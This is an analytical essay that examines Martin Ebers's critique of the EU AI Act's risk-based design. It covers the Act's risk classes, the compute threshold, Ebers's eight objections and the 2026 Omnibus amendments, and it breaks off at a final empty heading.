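# Martin Ebers's argument that the EU AI Act is not truly risk-based

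## The AI Act's risk categories and the standard Ebers applies

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Its legislators describe it as risk-based, meaning that the rules get stricter as the risk increases. Martin Ebers, a professor of IT law at the University of Tartu in Estonia, disputes that description in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He argues that risk-based regulation is the right approach to AI but that important provisions of the Act do not follow it. He thinks the EU can fix most of these faults through the way it applies the law.

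### How the Act sorts AI

The Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. In its overview *AI Act*, the European Commission shows the categories as a four-level pyramid.

The top risk category consists of practices that Article 5 bans outright. The Commission counts nine, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage to build facial recognition databases. The newest ban covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

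The next category is high-risk systems, which companies may sell and use in the EU only if the systems meet the requirements of Articles 8 to 15. These cover risk management, training data, technical documentation and cybersecurity, among other things. The European Commission's *Article 6*, the official online text of the rule, sets out two ways a system can be classed as high-risk. First, a system is high-risk if it is a product, or the safety component of a product, under the EU laws in Annex I, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product before it goes on sale. An example is a component that keeps a surgical robot safe. Second, a system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, such as employment and education. The listed uses include sorting job applicants' CVs and scoring exams.

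Under Article 6(3), a system listed in Annex III does not count as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. To qualify, it must do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepare for an assessment that someone else makes. Systems that profile people cannot qualify. The provider, roughly the developer, decides alone whether a system qualifies, but must document that decision before the system goes on sale, register the system and show the documentation to the authorities on request.

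Below the high-risk class, Article 50 imposes transparency duties. For example, providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text must mark the output. All other systems carry few duties or none. The Bundesnetzagentur, a German federal regulator, says in *Risk levels* that the vast majority of applications present no particular risk, including spam filters, personalised product suggestions and computer games.

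General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind OpenAI's GPTs and Google's Gemini, fall outside the pyramid of risk categories. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on them, but the Council and the Parliament added one during the negotiations. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note that its staff updated in October 2026, explains that the Act regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk", have extra duties. Ebers considers this separate treatment of general-purpose models one of the Act's departures from a risk-based approach.

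Eight of the nine prohibitions have applied since February 2025, and the newest, on sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material, applies from 2 December 2026. The duties for general-purpose models and the transparency duties also apply already. In July 2026 the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. The classification rules in dispute are therefore not yet binding on anyone.

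Risk is meant to tie the levels together. Point 2 of the European Commission's *Article 3*, from the same online edition, defines it by two things taken together: how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The definition does not specify how to combine the two, so a rare catastrophe and a frequent nuisance can each score high or low. It also leaves out the good a system might do, which matters a great deal to Ebers.

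In Recital 26 of the AI Act, the legislators committed to matching the type and content of the rules to the "intensity and scope" of the risks that AI systems can generate. A recital is a passage in the preamble of an EU law that explains the law's purpose but imposes no duties of its own. Ebers judges the Act by that commitment.

### Three versions and one sponsor

Ebers first made the argument in a study of the same title, whose internet sources were last checked on 19 June 2024. Stanford Law School published the longest version on 21 October 2024 as a working paper of a technology law forum it runs with the University of Vienna. The article in the *European Journal of Risk Regulation* leaves out the working paper's survey of AI policy in other countries and its chapter on revising the EU's sector-specific laws, but the criticism of the Act is the same.

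All three versions date from before February 2025, when the first of the Act's duties began to apply. Ebers was therefore criticising the Act's text before anyone had seen regulators work with it.

In each version, Ebers thanks the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA Europe), a technology trade association, for supporting the research. He describes the work as "independent academic research" in both the study and the journal article. In a press release of 20 June 2024, *AI Act Lacks Genuine Risk-Based Approach, Reveals New Study With Concrete Fixes*, CCIA Europe also called the report independent, but said it had commissioned it. A trade association has an interest in lighter duties for its members, and a standard that gives weight to benefits and burdens will tend to favour lighter duties. This is a reason to examine the standard closely, but it does not show that the standard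 is wrong. Ebers also finds places where the Act regulates too little, which one would not expect in a paper written to serve its sponsor.

### Which kind of risk-based regulation?

Many governments say they regulate AI by risk. The working paper's survey includes Canada's rules for automated decisions by public bodies, a voluntary framework from the US standards institute NIST, and the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries signed at a British summit in 2023. Ebers concludes that the meaning of a risk-based approach differs considerably among them. So a critic who calls a law insufficiently risk-based must first say what the law should have aimed for.

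Ebers draws on the work of Cary Coglianese, a professor of law and political science at the University of Pennsylvania. In *The Law and Economics of Risk Regulation* (2020), Coglianese describes principles for deciding how strict a rule should be, from which Ebers takes four possible aims. A regulator may try to eliminate all risk, reduce it to an acceptable level, reduce it until the costs become unbearable, or find a proportionate balance between reducing risk and the costs of regulation. Ebers also calls this last aim the efficiency approach.

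The choice among such aims is not a technicality, as Coglianese showed with a small invented example in The Regulatory Review's *What Does Risk-Based Regulation Mean?* (2019). A regulator can take only one of four measures, each against a different danger, and knows all the figures with near certainty:

| Measure | Probability of harm | Size of harm | Benefit of acting | Cost of acting | Net benefit |
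|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | $100 | $10 | $55 | −$45 |
| B | 0.3 | $80 | $24 | $40 | −$16 |
| C | 0.5 | $60 | $30 | $25 | $5 |
| D | 0.7 | $40 | $28 | $10 | $18 |

The benefit of acting equals the probability multiplied by the size of the harm. A regulator who targets the worst harm picks A. One who targets the largest risk, which accounts for probability, picks C. If any cost above $35 is excessive, C and D remain. If any risk above $20 is unacceptable, B, C and D qualify for action. A regulator who wants the greatest net benefit picks D, which addresses the smallest harm in the table.

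These choices all use the same risk figures, so they are all risk-based in some sense. They differ in the policy principle they follow, which no risk assessment can supply. Coglianese thinks "risk-informed" would be the better word.

Ebers reads the AI Act as pursuing the fourth aim, the proportionate balance. His evidence is again Recital 26, which gives a "proportionate and effective" set of rules as the purpose of the risk-based approach. He links the word "proportionate" to Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union, under which EU action may not go beyond what the objectives of the treaties require. A protocol to the treaties adds that legislators must keep the burdens on companies, citizens and public authorities as small as possible and in proportion to the objective. On this reading, the legislators wanted the best available balance between protection and the benefits of AI, rather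 than zero risk or safety regardless of the burden.

This is plausible, though the treaty does not require it. Applying the necessity test in Article 5(4) means taking the objective as given and checking whether a lighter rule would have achieved it, whereas maximising net benefit also means weighing the objective itself. A legislature that wanted to reduce the risks of AI to an acceptable level without needless paperwork could satisfy Article 5(4). The protocol's word "commensurate" gives Ebers stronger support. The EU's later description of the Act's purposes is consistent with either reading, since the first recital of the Omnibus lists the uptake of AI and support for innovation alongside a "high level of protection" for health, safety and fundamental rights.

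In Ebers's title, "truly" risk-based means faithful to one of the aims Coglianese identifies. Someone who believes the Act is meant to keep risk at an acceptable level can agree with Ebers about what the Act contains without seeing its lack of a cost-benefit test as a fault.

### Five features of a proportionate law

Ebers finds that the Act contains all the typical elements of risk-based laws. It provides for assessing risks, sorting systems into classes, considering the wider effects on users, society and the environment, and keeping the risks under control. Article 9, for instance, obliges providers of high-risk systems to identify foreseeable risks and take measures against them. The sorting is mostly top-down. The legislators, and to some extent the Commission, decide which class a system belongs to, and providers have a say mainly through the Article 6(3) exemption.

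Ebers's complaint is about how well the Act's provisions serve its aim. He names five features that a legislator seeking a proportionate balance should provide.

The first is risk-benefit analysis, which weighs a system's possible harms against its possible benefits. Drawing on the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, Ebers argues that people normally accept a risk for the sake of some gain, so nobody can judge which risks are acceptable without considering the gain. The analysis must also include the harm of not using AI. Ebers cites a 2020 European Parliament text that called underuse a major threat and warned of economic stagnation and poor implementation of programmes such as the EU Green Deal.

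Technology neutrality means that a law regulates the risks of applications rather than the underlying technology. If a simple formula and a neural network turn down the same loan applicants, the same duties should apply to both. Ebers gives equal treatment and durability as reasons for neutrality. Lawmakers who tie their rules to one technique have to rewrite them when the technique changes. EU data protection law already recognises the principle.

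Because governments use the risks of AI to justify intervening, Ebers also wants classification to rest on sufficient empirical data and a common, clear method for deciding which risks belong in which class. He applies proportionality to individual cases as well. The duties should match the risk of a particular system used for a particular purpose, so that companies do not carry a heavier burden than that risk warrants.

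The last feature is adaptability. No one can reliably assess in advance what a new technology will do in a given field, so some classifications will be wrong. Legislators, regulators and the companies that manage the risks must therefore monitor AI systems throughout their lifetime, reassess them periodically and make corrections.

These five depend on the fourth aim to different degrees. Risk-benefit analysis depends on it almost entirely, and the demand for proportionate burdens also depends on it. Evidence and adaptability depend on it less, because even a regulator trying to eliminate every risk would need to know where the risks are and would want to correct mistakes. Technology neutrality has a separate origin as a general principle for regulating information technology. A reader who rejects Ebers's view of the Act's purpose would therefore still have to answer the criticism that its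 risk classes lack evidence. Ebers presents the list as arguable and incomplete.

### What Ebers concedes

Ebers follows the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risks in the strict sense, which have known probabilities and measurable effects, and uncertainties, which nobody can quantify because the effects of the technology are still unknown. There are also effects that no one has thought of yet. Much of the worry about AI concerns uncertainty, which a definition of risk based on probability and severity can do little to capture.

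Ebers acknowledges that risk-based regulation has limits. Regulators find it hard to specify risks, add them together and decide how much risk is acceptable, and values conflict. Regulators may also rely too heavily on numbers or overlook harm to individuals when they look at society as a whole. Some harms cannot be measured. Others mix measurable facts with policy choices that the numbers hide. For example, an auditor can measure how often a hiring tool rejects women and men, but how large a gap the law should tolerate is a policy choice. In such cases, Ebers writes, one has to ask whether a risk-based approach is appropriate or whether lawmakers should use another technique, such as giving people enforceable rights. Risk-based regulation usually needs to be combined with other rules.

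Ebers does not think any of this counts against risk-based regulation as a whole. Such regulation makes governments set priorities, lets regulators with small budgets concentrate on the most dangerous products, and can help balance benefits against risks. But each of these advantages depends on someone being able to rank the risks. The demand for evidence is easiest to meet for physical safety, because engineers can count failures and injuries, and hardest to meet for fundamental rights, which the Act protects by the same method.

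## Ebers's eight objections to the Act

Some of Ebers's eight objections to the Act concern rules that are too strict, others concern gaps, and the last two have little to do with risk.

### Fundamental rights on a scale of risk

The EU has no general power to harmonise its member states' human rights law. It based the AI Act mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets it remove barriers to trade. Ebers thinks a law whose primary goal is to open and shape a market is very likely to fail to protect rights. The Act gives individuals only two rights, to complain to a supervisory authority and to get an explanation of certain decisions.

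Ebers also doubts that risk assessment suits rights, because risk is a matter of degree, while an action either violates a right or does not. Citing the legal scholars Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave, he grants that violations differ in scale and culpability, but denies that anyone can simply rank them from trivial to serious. Regulators also tend to measure risk across a whole population, so an average can hide a grave harm to a few people, or a gain in efficiency can outweigh it.

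That last point comes from Kaminski, in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), who is more sceptical of the whole approach. Kaminski argues that risk regulation typically assumes people will adopt a technology despite its harms. A more faithful version of the approach would still make that assumption, and it would not answer Ebers's first objection either. This objection is an odd member of the list because Ebers is complaining that the Act uses a risk-based approach where it does not belong, while in the other seven he argues that the Act is not risk-based enough.

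### No weighing of benefits

Ebers finds no general provision in the Act for weighing a system's harms against its benefits. His example is an AI-based medical device that is accurate but opaque, so nobody can trace how it reaches its results. He cites studies in which certain opaque models, such as deep neural networks, were much more accurate than transparent ones, although some data scientists want regulators to allow only models that people can interpret.

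Suppose that, of 100 tumours, an opaque model finds 95 and an interpretable model finds 88. Doctors using the opaque model would catch seven more tumours but could not check its reasoning. The EU's Medical Device Regulation accepts a risk if the benefits outweigh it, so a manufacturer could sell the opaque device by showing that the seven extra tumours matter more than the opacity. The AI Act also applies whenever an outside body has to assess the device. It requires transparency but has no rule on whether greater accuracy can make up for a lack of it. Ebers concludes that the law is unclear and that a risk-based reading must allow the trade-off.

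A real assessment would need more than two figures, including, for instance, how many healthy patients each model sends for a biopsy. It would also need to show which patients benefit. Suppose 20 of the 100 tumours are in patients from an ethnic minority. The opaque model might find 16 of these and 79 of the other 80, while the interpretable model finds 18 and 70. The opaque model still finds more tumours overall, 95 to 88, but the minority patients are worse off with it. Ebers warns about this kind of society-wide trade-off when discussing fundamental rights, but he does not explain how a risk-benefit analysis should deal with it.

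He also overstates the gap when he writes that the Act does not consider the potential benefits of AI. The amended Act, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires a risk-benefit analysis from police who want to use live facial recognition in public. Under Article 5(2), they must consider how serious, likely and widespread the harm would be if they did not use it, as well as the consequences for the rights of everyone concerned. The ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools also has an exception for medical and safety reasons. But the Act has no explicit rule of this kind for ordinary high-risk systems such as the tumour detector.

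### Little evidence behind the categories

Ebers argues that the legislators never properly explained their choice of categories. The Act lists the banned practices without giving criteria for choosing them. Article 7 gives criteria for Annex III, but these govern later changes to the list, and Ebers found no EU document showing how anyone had used them to pick the original eight areas. The Commission conceded in its 2021 impact assessment that "robust and representative evidence" of harm from AI was scarce.

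Much of his case rests on *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights!* (2023), in which the legal scholars Grozdanovski and De Cooman studied how the Commission prepared its proposal. They concentrated on a public consultation about the Commission's White Paper on AI, which ran from February to June 2020. The consultation had 60 questions and drew 1,216 respondents from 49 countries, nearly 60% of them from Germany, Belgium, France, Spain and the United Kingdom.

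The Commission gave respondents the White Paper's definition of "high-risk" and asked whether they agreed with it, instead of asking how they understood the term. About 22% agreed, 5% disagreed and 63% gave no answer. On another closed question, 38% wanted to limit new compulsory requirements to high-risk systems, 27% disagreed and 18% had a different opinion. In their written comments, respondents generally preferred separate rules for each sector, but the Commission proposed a single law for all sectors. When asked which uses worried them most, respondents named recruitment tools, which are in Annex III, but also lethal autonomous weapons, which the Act does not cover. Grozdanovski and De Cooman call the exercise "pro-forma" fact-finding to support a choice the Commission had already made.

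They also looked at why Annex III includes systems that assess students. The Commission cited three cases: a dispute over discrimination in PhD applications at the University of Texas, and the grading algorithms that the UK and Ireland used in 2020. It had no statistics on how often such systems cause harm. Three cases show that the harm is possible, but not that it is more common or more serious than the harm from systems the Commission left out.

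Grozdanovski and De Cooman's findings are solid on the consultation but much less so on whatever else the Commission knew. The Commission said it had also relied on an external study of the available evidence, closed expert webinars and many conferences. Grozdanovski and De Cooman could not see the study, the webinars or the more than 450 position papers that respondents had attached to their answers. The missing study is probably the *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) by Andrea Renda and colleagues, which is now public. Grozdanovski and De Cooman also examined the 2021 proposal, not the final Act. Ebers cites a March 2022 paper by the law professor Lilian Edwards for his claim that the Council and the Parliament later added categories with little or no justification, but the Parliament did not adopt its position until June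 2023.

Ebers calls the categories "largely arbitrary". Grozdanovski and De Cooman offer the kinder explanation that the Commission treated evidence as secondary because it wanted strong protection for rights and a law consistent with existing EU legislation. These reasons are not empirical, and the EU's Court of Justice has demanded more in other fields. In *Monsanto* (2011), it held that protective measures cannot rest on a purely hypothetical view of the risk and need as complete a risk assessment as the circumstances allow. Grozdanovski and De Cooman think the Commission would struggle to meet that standard with the AI Act, but they speculate that the Court might apply a looser one where the danger is to rights.

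### Categories fixed in advance

Even a well-researched category can fit a particular system badly. Annex III describes typical uses, and a system with one of those uses counts as high-risk before anyone has assessed it. Ebers would prefer case-by-case classification, and he finds that the fixed list includes some systems that are not high-risk and misses some that are.

Ebers objects that the Act puts the burden of proof on providers whose tools should not have been in the high-risk class to begin with. For example, a tool that finds duplicate records among job applications does little harm, but it can fall under Annex III because an employer uses it in recruitment. Its provider then has to show that the tool qualifies for the Article 6(3) exemption.

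The burden is lighter than the phrase suggests. The *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat the exemption as a "filter" that providers apply themselves, so the duplicate finder's provider faces some paperwork and the chance that an authority will later disagree. This is a real burden for a small company with many such tools, but far lighter than meeting Articles 8 to 15.

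The opposite error is more serious. Ebers points to robots that talk with elderly people in care every day, and to apps that give workout instructions or nutrition tips. If such a product is not legally a medical device, neither the medical device rules nor Annex III makes it high-risk. Yet it can affect its users' physical and mental health. Its provider may have no duties under the Act except transparency, while the maker of a medical device with similar risks must meet all the high-risk requirements. This criticism would hold even if the Act's only aim were to keep risk at an acceptable level.

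The fixed list also weakens the Act's risk management duty. Article 9 applies only to providers whose systems are already classified as high-risk, so the care robot's provider does not have to look for risks. Ebers argues that, in practice, the providers it does cover mostly reduce risks that the law has presumed and do little to establish how large those risks are.

Ebers is less convincing about some of the Act's other gaps. He says it makes no sense that the Act does not apply to killer robots, to systems that EU companies develop for dictators or hackers abroad, or to autonomous vehicles, aircraft and ships. But national security is a matter for the member states, and vehicles, aircraft and ships have their own safety laws. Ebers himself gives a reason for the export gap in a footnote, where he notes that the Act's legal basis is the internal market, which is hardly affected by a system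 that nobody uses in the EU. These exclusions follow from the limits of the EU's powers and its choice to regulate some products under other laws, so they are weak evidence of how well the Act's drafters judged risk.

He also worries that the Commission will not update Annex III quickly enough, and that the legislators perhaps should not have given it the power to do so. His own proposals for repairing the Act rely on that power.

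### Systemic risk and the compute threshold

A general-purpose model has no single use, so the legislators could not classify it by use. They instead created a separate class for models with systemic risk. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Ebers says this approach has nothing in common with risk-based regulation as he understands it.

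His first reason is that the definition is vague. Under Article 3, a systemic risk is one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act therefore classifies a model by comparing it with its competitors, without requiring anyone to estimate the harm it might do. Providers also have little idea what to test for, because the definition covers harm to society as a whole.

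Ebers goes further and says that systemic risks do not concern the probability of a particular harm. That is doubtful, because the Act's definition of risk as probability combined with severity applies throughout the Act, including to the word "risk" in "systemic risk". His claim that nobody can quantify these risks in the same way as the others is more plausible. Providers now have more guidance than when he wrote. For example, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how a company should divide responsibility for systemic risk among its staff under the EU's code of practice for these models.

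His other target is a number. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. Engineers usually estimate the total as follows:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. For each token, the computer performs roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Here is what the formula gives for three invented models:

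| Parameters | Training tokens | Training operations | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 15 trillion | 9.0 × 10^24 | No |
| 120 billion | 15 trillion | 1.08 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 100 billion | 17 trillion | 1.02 × 10^25 | Yes |

The first and third models could have the same design and differ only in that the third was trained on 13% more text. There is no reason to think a model becomes dangerous at that point.

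Ebers gives three arguments against the threshold. First, risk also depends on the model's architecture, the quality of its training and the context in which people use it. Second, models below the threshold can be as risky as larger ones, and can even outperform them. Third, the threshold was a political compromise. Citing the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, Ebers reports that France and Germany lobbied to keep two start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, below it.

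The first two arguments show that computation is a rough proxy for risk. The third explains where the line fell, but does not show that a better line was available. Computation has the practical advantage that a company can calculate it before training starts, whereas it can test for dangerous abilities only once it has a model. Any numerical limit will also produce near misses like those in the table. This one may well be arbitrary, but exceeding it creates only a presumption that a model belongs in the class. A provider can argue that its model does not belong there, and the Commission can designate a model below the line under the criteria in Annex XIII.

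### What counts as AI

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with "varying levels of autonomy", that "may" adapt after deployment, and that infers from its input how to produce output such as predictions or decisions. Ebers notes that the definition sets no minimum level of autonomy and that the word "may" makes adaptation optional. He concludes that it covers almost all software, including deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. This is somewhat exaggerated, since a recital excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. But the definition includes both systems that reason from encoded knowledge and logic and systems that learn from data.

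Ebers thinks the Act is unfair to the makers of predictable software, because a deterministic system in a high-risk area has to meet the same requirements as one that uses machine learning. The Commission justified its proposal by pointing to the unpredictability of machine learning, and wrote many of the high-risk requirements with machine learning in mind. Ebers quotes the competition scholar Thibault Schrepel, who says the Act indirectly penalises systems that are safer and easier to control.

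Ebers wants the law to impose "different regulatory burdens on different designs", which is hard to reconcile with the technology neutrality he also demands. He even cites neutrality as a reason for the different burdens. The two demands are partly compatible. Neutrality means equal treatment for technologies with equivalent effects, so the law could treat unpredictable systems differently if they cause more harm. But then the regulator should look at the harm, which depends on more than predictability.

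A predictable system can do great damage. The British grading algorithm of 2020, one of the three cases the Commission cited on student assessment, was a fixed statistical formula that relied heavily on each school's past results. It treated pupils unfairly, and because the same formula applied to every pupil, its faults affected many at once. Ebers can still reasonably ask that particular duties apply only where they have a purpose. Rules on the quality of training data, for instance, make no sense for a system without training data.

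### Overlapping laws and regulators

The AI Act applies on top of existing EU law, and Ebers gives three examples of the problems this causes. Data protection law entitles people to human intervention in fully automated decisions and to meaningful information about them. The AI Act requires human oversight and a right to an explanation for high-risk systems, but with different conditions and consequences. The Medical Device Regulation defines terms such as "importer" and "putting into service" differently from the AI Act, and neither law has a rule for which one prevails. The Machinery Regulation requires a record of data on safety-related decisions, while the AI Act requires automatic logs of events throughout a system's lifetime.

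Ebers argues that such double burdens conflict with a risk-based approach, because a company's duties should match the risk. The link is weak, since duplicate paperwork and poor risk classification are separate problems, and legislators could fix either without fixing the other.

The change to machinery rules shows that removing an overlap between laws does not in itself make products safer. In 2026 the EU moved the Machinery Regulation to the part of Annex I where sector-specific law takes the lead. The stated reason, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, a guide to the amendments, was that applying the regulation together with the AI Act might lead to overlaps. Two trade union officials, Ståhl and Romani (2026), replied in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* that the Commission now has until August 2028 to write the AI safeguards into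 machinery law. They imagine a forklift truck whose AI emergency brake fails to recognise a person, with no record to show why.

The eighth objection concerns the authorities that enforce these laws. Article 70 lets each member state choose its own, either an existing body such as the data protection authority or a new one like Spain's AI supervision agency. Ebers expects duplicate and inconsistent proceedings and, at worst, two fines for the same conduct, although the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids punishing anyone twice for the same offence. He says the Act lacks specific provisions on how the authorities should cooperate. The complaint is serious, but it would apply just as much to a law that treated every AI system alike.

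## How Ebers would apply the Act, and what the EU has done since

Ebers thinks the Commission, the member states and the courts can correct most of these faults with powers the Act already gives them, and that EU law obliges them to try.

### The duty to apply the Act by risk

Ebers derives this duty from the Act's purpose and from the principle of proportionality. The legislators chose a risk-based approach in Recital 26, so anyone who writes detailed rules under the Act, enforces it or interprets it in court must respect that choice. Proportionality also ranks above ordinary legislation. Ebers quotes the EU Court of Justice's 1990 *Fedesa* judgment, under which authorities that can choose between several suitable measures must take the least onerous one.

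*Fedesa* supports Ebers's argument less than the quotation suggests. The veterinary medicine industry had challenged an EU ban on giving certain hormones to livestock, arguing that it had no scientific basis. The Court upheld the ban because the legislature had wide discretion in farm policy, and the Court would strike down a measure only if it was manifestly inappropriate.

Proportionality is more useful where the wording of a law allows several readings, as with a duty to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. A closed list of high-risk uses doesn't leave that room for interpretation, and a recital cannot override an article.

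In its October 2026 report on the code of practice for general-purpose models, the European Commission uses proportionality much as Ebers recommends. It interprets one of the code's commitments in the light of both proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that courts should read a rule so that it achieves its purpose. *Effet utile* can favour a stricter reading, so a faithful application of the Act will not always be lenient.

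### Changing the list of high-risk uses

Ebers's most ambitious proposal concerns Annex III and the Article 6(3) exemption. The Commission can change both by delegated act, a binding rule that amends or supplements parts of a law within limits the law sets. Ebers wants the Commission to base every change on solid evidence and to treat a system's benefits as an independent criterion, weighed against the risks. Under Article 7(2)(j), the Commission must already consider the size and likelihood of the benefits, but only as one factor among many in an assessment of risk.

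The conditions attached to these powers decide how far the repair can go:

| Provision | What the Commission can do | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Article 7(1) | Add or modify a use in Annex III | The use belongs to one of the eight areas, and its risk is at least as great as that of the uses already listed |
| Article 7(3) | Remove a use from Annex III | The use no longer poses any significant risk, and removing it does not lower the overall level of protection |
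| Article 6(6) | Add or modify a ground for exemption | There is concrete and reliable evidence that some listed systems pose no significant risk |
| Article 6(7) | Delete a ground for exemption | Concrete and reliable evidence shows that protection would fall if the ground stayed |

None of these conditions lets benefits outweigh a significant risk. Suppose exam-marking systems wrongly fail one pupil in 500, but save teachers a lot of time and give every pupil faster feedback. On Ebers's approach, the Commission could decide that the gain is worth the harm and take exam marking off the list. Under Article 7(3), however, it would first have to find that wrongly failing one pupil in 500 is not a significant risk.

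Ebers correctly points out in a footnote that the benefit factor also applies to removals. The Commission might read this factor generously and argue that large benefits make a risk less significant. But it would still have to show that the removal did not lower the level of protection, and saving teachers time does not protect anyone. Parliament and the Council would have to amend Article 7 to make benefits an independent criterion for removal.

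The Commission's power to add uses is also limited, because it cannot create new areas, such as one for health and wellbeing. This affects Ebers's best examples of under-regulation. An app that gives workout instructions does not belong to any of the eight existing areas, though the Commission might stretch the area on essential public and private services to cover a care robot.

Ebers argues that the standard of "concrete and reliable evidence" should govern all the risk categories. The Act sets this standard for changing the exemption from high-risk status, but Article 7, which covers changes to the list of high-risk uses, has no such phrase. The Act therefore requires firmer evidence for changing the exemption than for changing the list. Ebers attributes the phrase to Article 6(5), which in the published Act obliges the Commission to issue guidelines. It is actually in Article 6(6) and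 6(7), which he cites correctly elsewhere for the power to change the exemption. The error does not affect his argument.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the Act but did not change Annex III's list of high-risk uses, Article 7 or the four grounds for exemption. Parliament and the Council also keep their veto over the Commission's changes. Each has at least three months to object to a delegated act, and either can revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts. These checks partly address Ebers's worry that the legislators delegated too much power to the Commission.

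### Guidelines on classification

Guidelines should be the quickest of these tools, because neither Parliament nor the Council has to approve them. But the Commission missed its deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on high-risk classification. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that the delay played a key role in speeding the Omnibus through, while more than 110 European businesses and other groups lobbied for a two-year pause.

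The drafts appeared on 19 May 2026. They have separate parts on general principles, Annex III and AI in products, according to Data Protection Report's legal blog post *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). In *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), the compliance company Secure Privacy expected a final version by the end of the year.

In its part on general principles, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) makes classification depend on the provider's intended use of the system. The Commission would judge this from the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents taken together. If a company sold a chatbot for every kind of office work and its advertisement showed the chatbot ranking job applicants, the company could not escape the high-risk class by excluding recruitment in its terms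 of service.

This makes the class harder to evade, but it does not bring classification closer to what Ebers wants, because under these principles classification does not depend on a system's error rate or its benefits. The Commission also asserts, without citing evidence, that the high-risk class covers only systems posing a significant risk, which is the point in dispute. It could hardly have introduced a risk-benefit test in guidelines, which are not binding and can only interpret Article 6. The guidelines can still help the maker of a harmless tool. The Commission has to include practical examples of systems that are high-risk and systems that are not, and a provider whose product resembles one of the low-risk examples can document its exemption with more confidence.

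### The compute threshold and systemic risk

Ebers's proposal for general-purpose models has a firmer legal basis. Article 51(3) empowers the Commission to amend the computing threshold and to supplement it with other benchmarks as algorithms and hardware improve. Ebers would use real-world evidence to set the threshold. He also thinks the Commission could replace computation with new benchmarks, but this is less certain because the Act's word is "supplement". The Omnibus changed neither the threshold nor this power.

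Ebers wanted industry, standards bodies, national authorities and civil society to work with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, on a common method for systemic risk. They would set it out in a code of practice. He expected difficulty because the drafters had until May 2025 to turn very vague rules into a code. He urged them to address only relevant risks and keep strictly to the text of the Act.

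Commitment 8 of the code now requires a company to assign four responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The company must give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and describe the arrangement in its safety framework. The European Commission compares these measures with good practice in other safety-critical industries. They answer part of Ebers's complaint that providers had no guidance. His deeper objection was that nobody can measure systemic risks as they measure other risks, and the measures leave this unresolved because a company can assign responsibility for a risk without being able to say how probable it is.

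The code also has less legal force than Ebers expected of such instruments. He treats codes and harmonised standards as similar tools that providers can rely on once the Commission approves them. Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Only they create a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that a provider who follows them complies with the law. The European Parliament's research service noted that by October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve the code through a binding act. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate, and providers may rely on the code if it is.

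### Lighter duties for simpler software

Ebers accepts that the Commission can only interpret the Act's broad definition of AI, not change it. The Commission adopted guidelines on the definition in 2025. It holds, and repeats in the draft on classification, that the definition does not cover every software application or automated decision system.

The Omnibus confirms, however, that the Act still covers AI without machine learning. It adds a list of codes showing which kinds of AI an outside assessment body is competent to examine, including one for expert systems and other AI based on symbols and knowledge. The amended Act therefore distinguishes between technologies to define assessors' expertise, but not to classify systems as high-risk.

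Ebers would make up for the broad definition by applying Articles 8 to 15 flexibly. The wording often allows this. Transparency must be "sufficient", accuracy must be "appropriate", and human oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. A fixed formula that anyone can check by hand needs less explanation than a neural network. Ebers also reads Article 10, on data quality, as applying only to systems trained on data. This is nearly right, but Article 10(6) still applies the data rules to the data developers use for testing other systems. That is sensible, because even a fixed formula can fail on unusual cases.

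Here the text supports Ebers, and his proposal requires no new law, but the guidance has been missing. In May 2026 the European Commission still described its guidelines on the high-risk requirements as future work. The standards that should turn words such as "appropriate" into technical tests were even further behind schedule. In May 2023 the Commission requested them by April 2025. It later extended the deadline to August 2025, but the standards bodies missed both dates. According to the European Parliament, the first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

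### Overlapping laws

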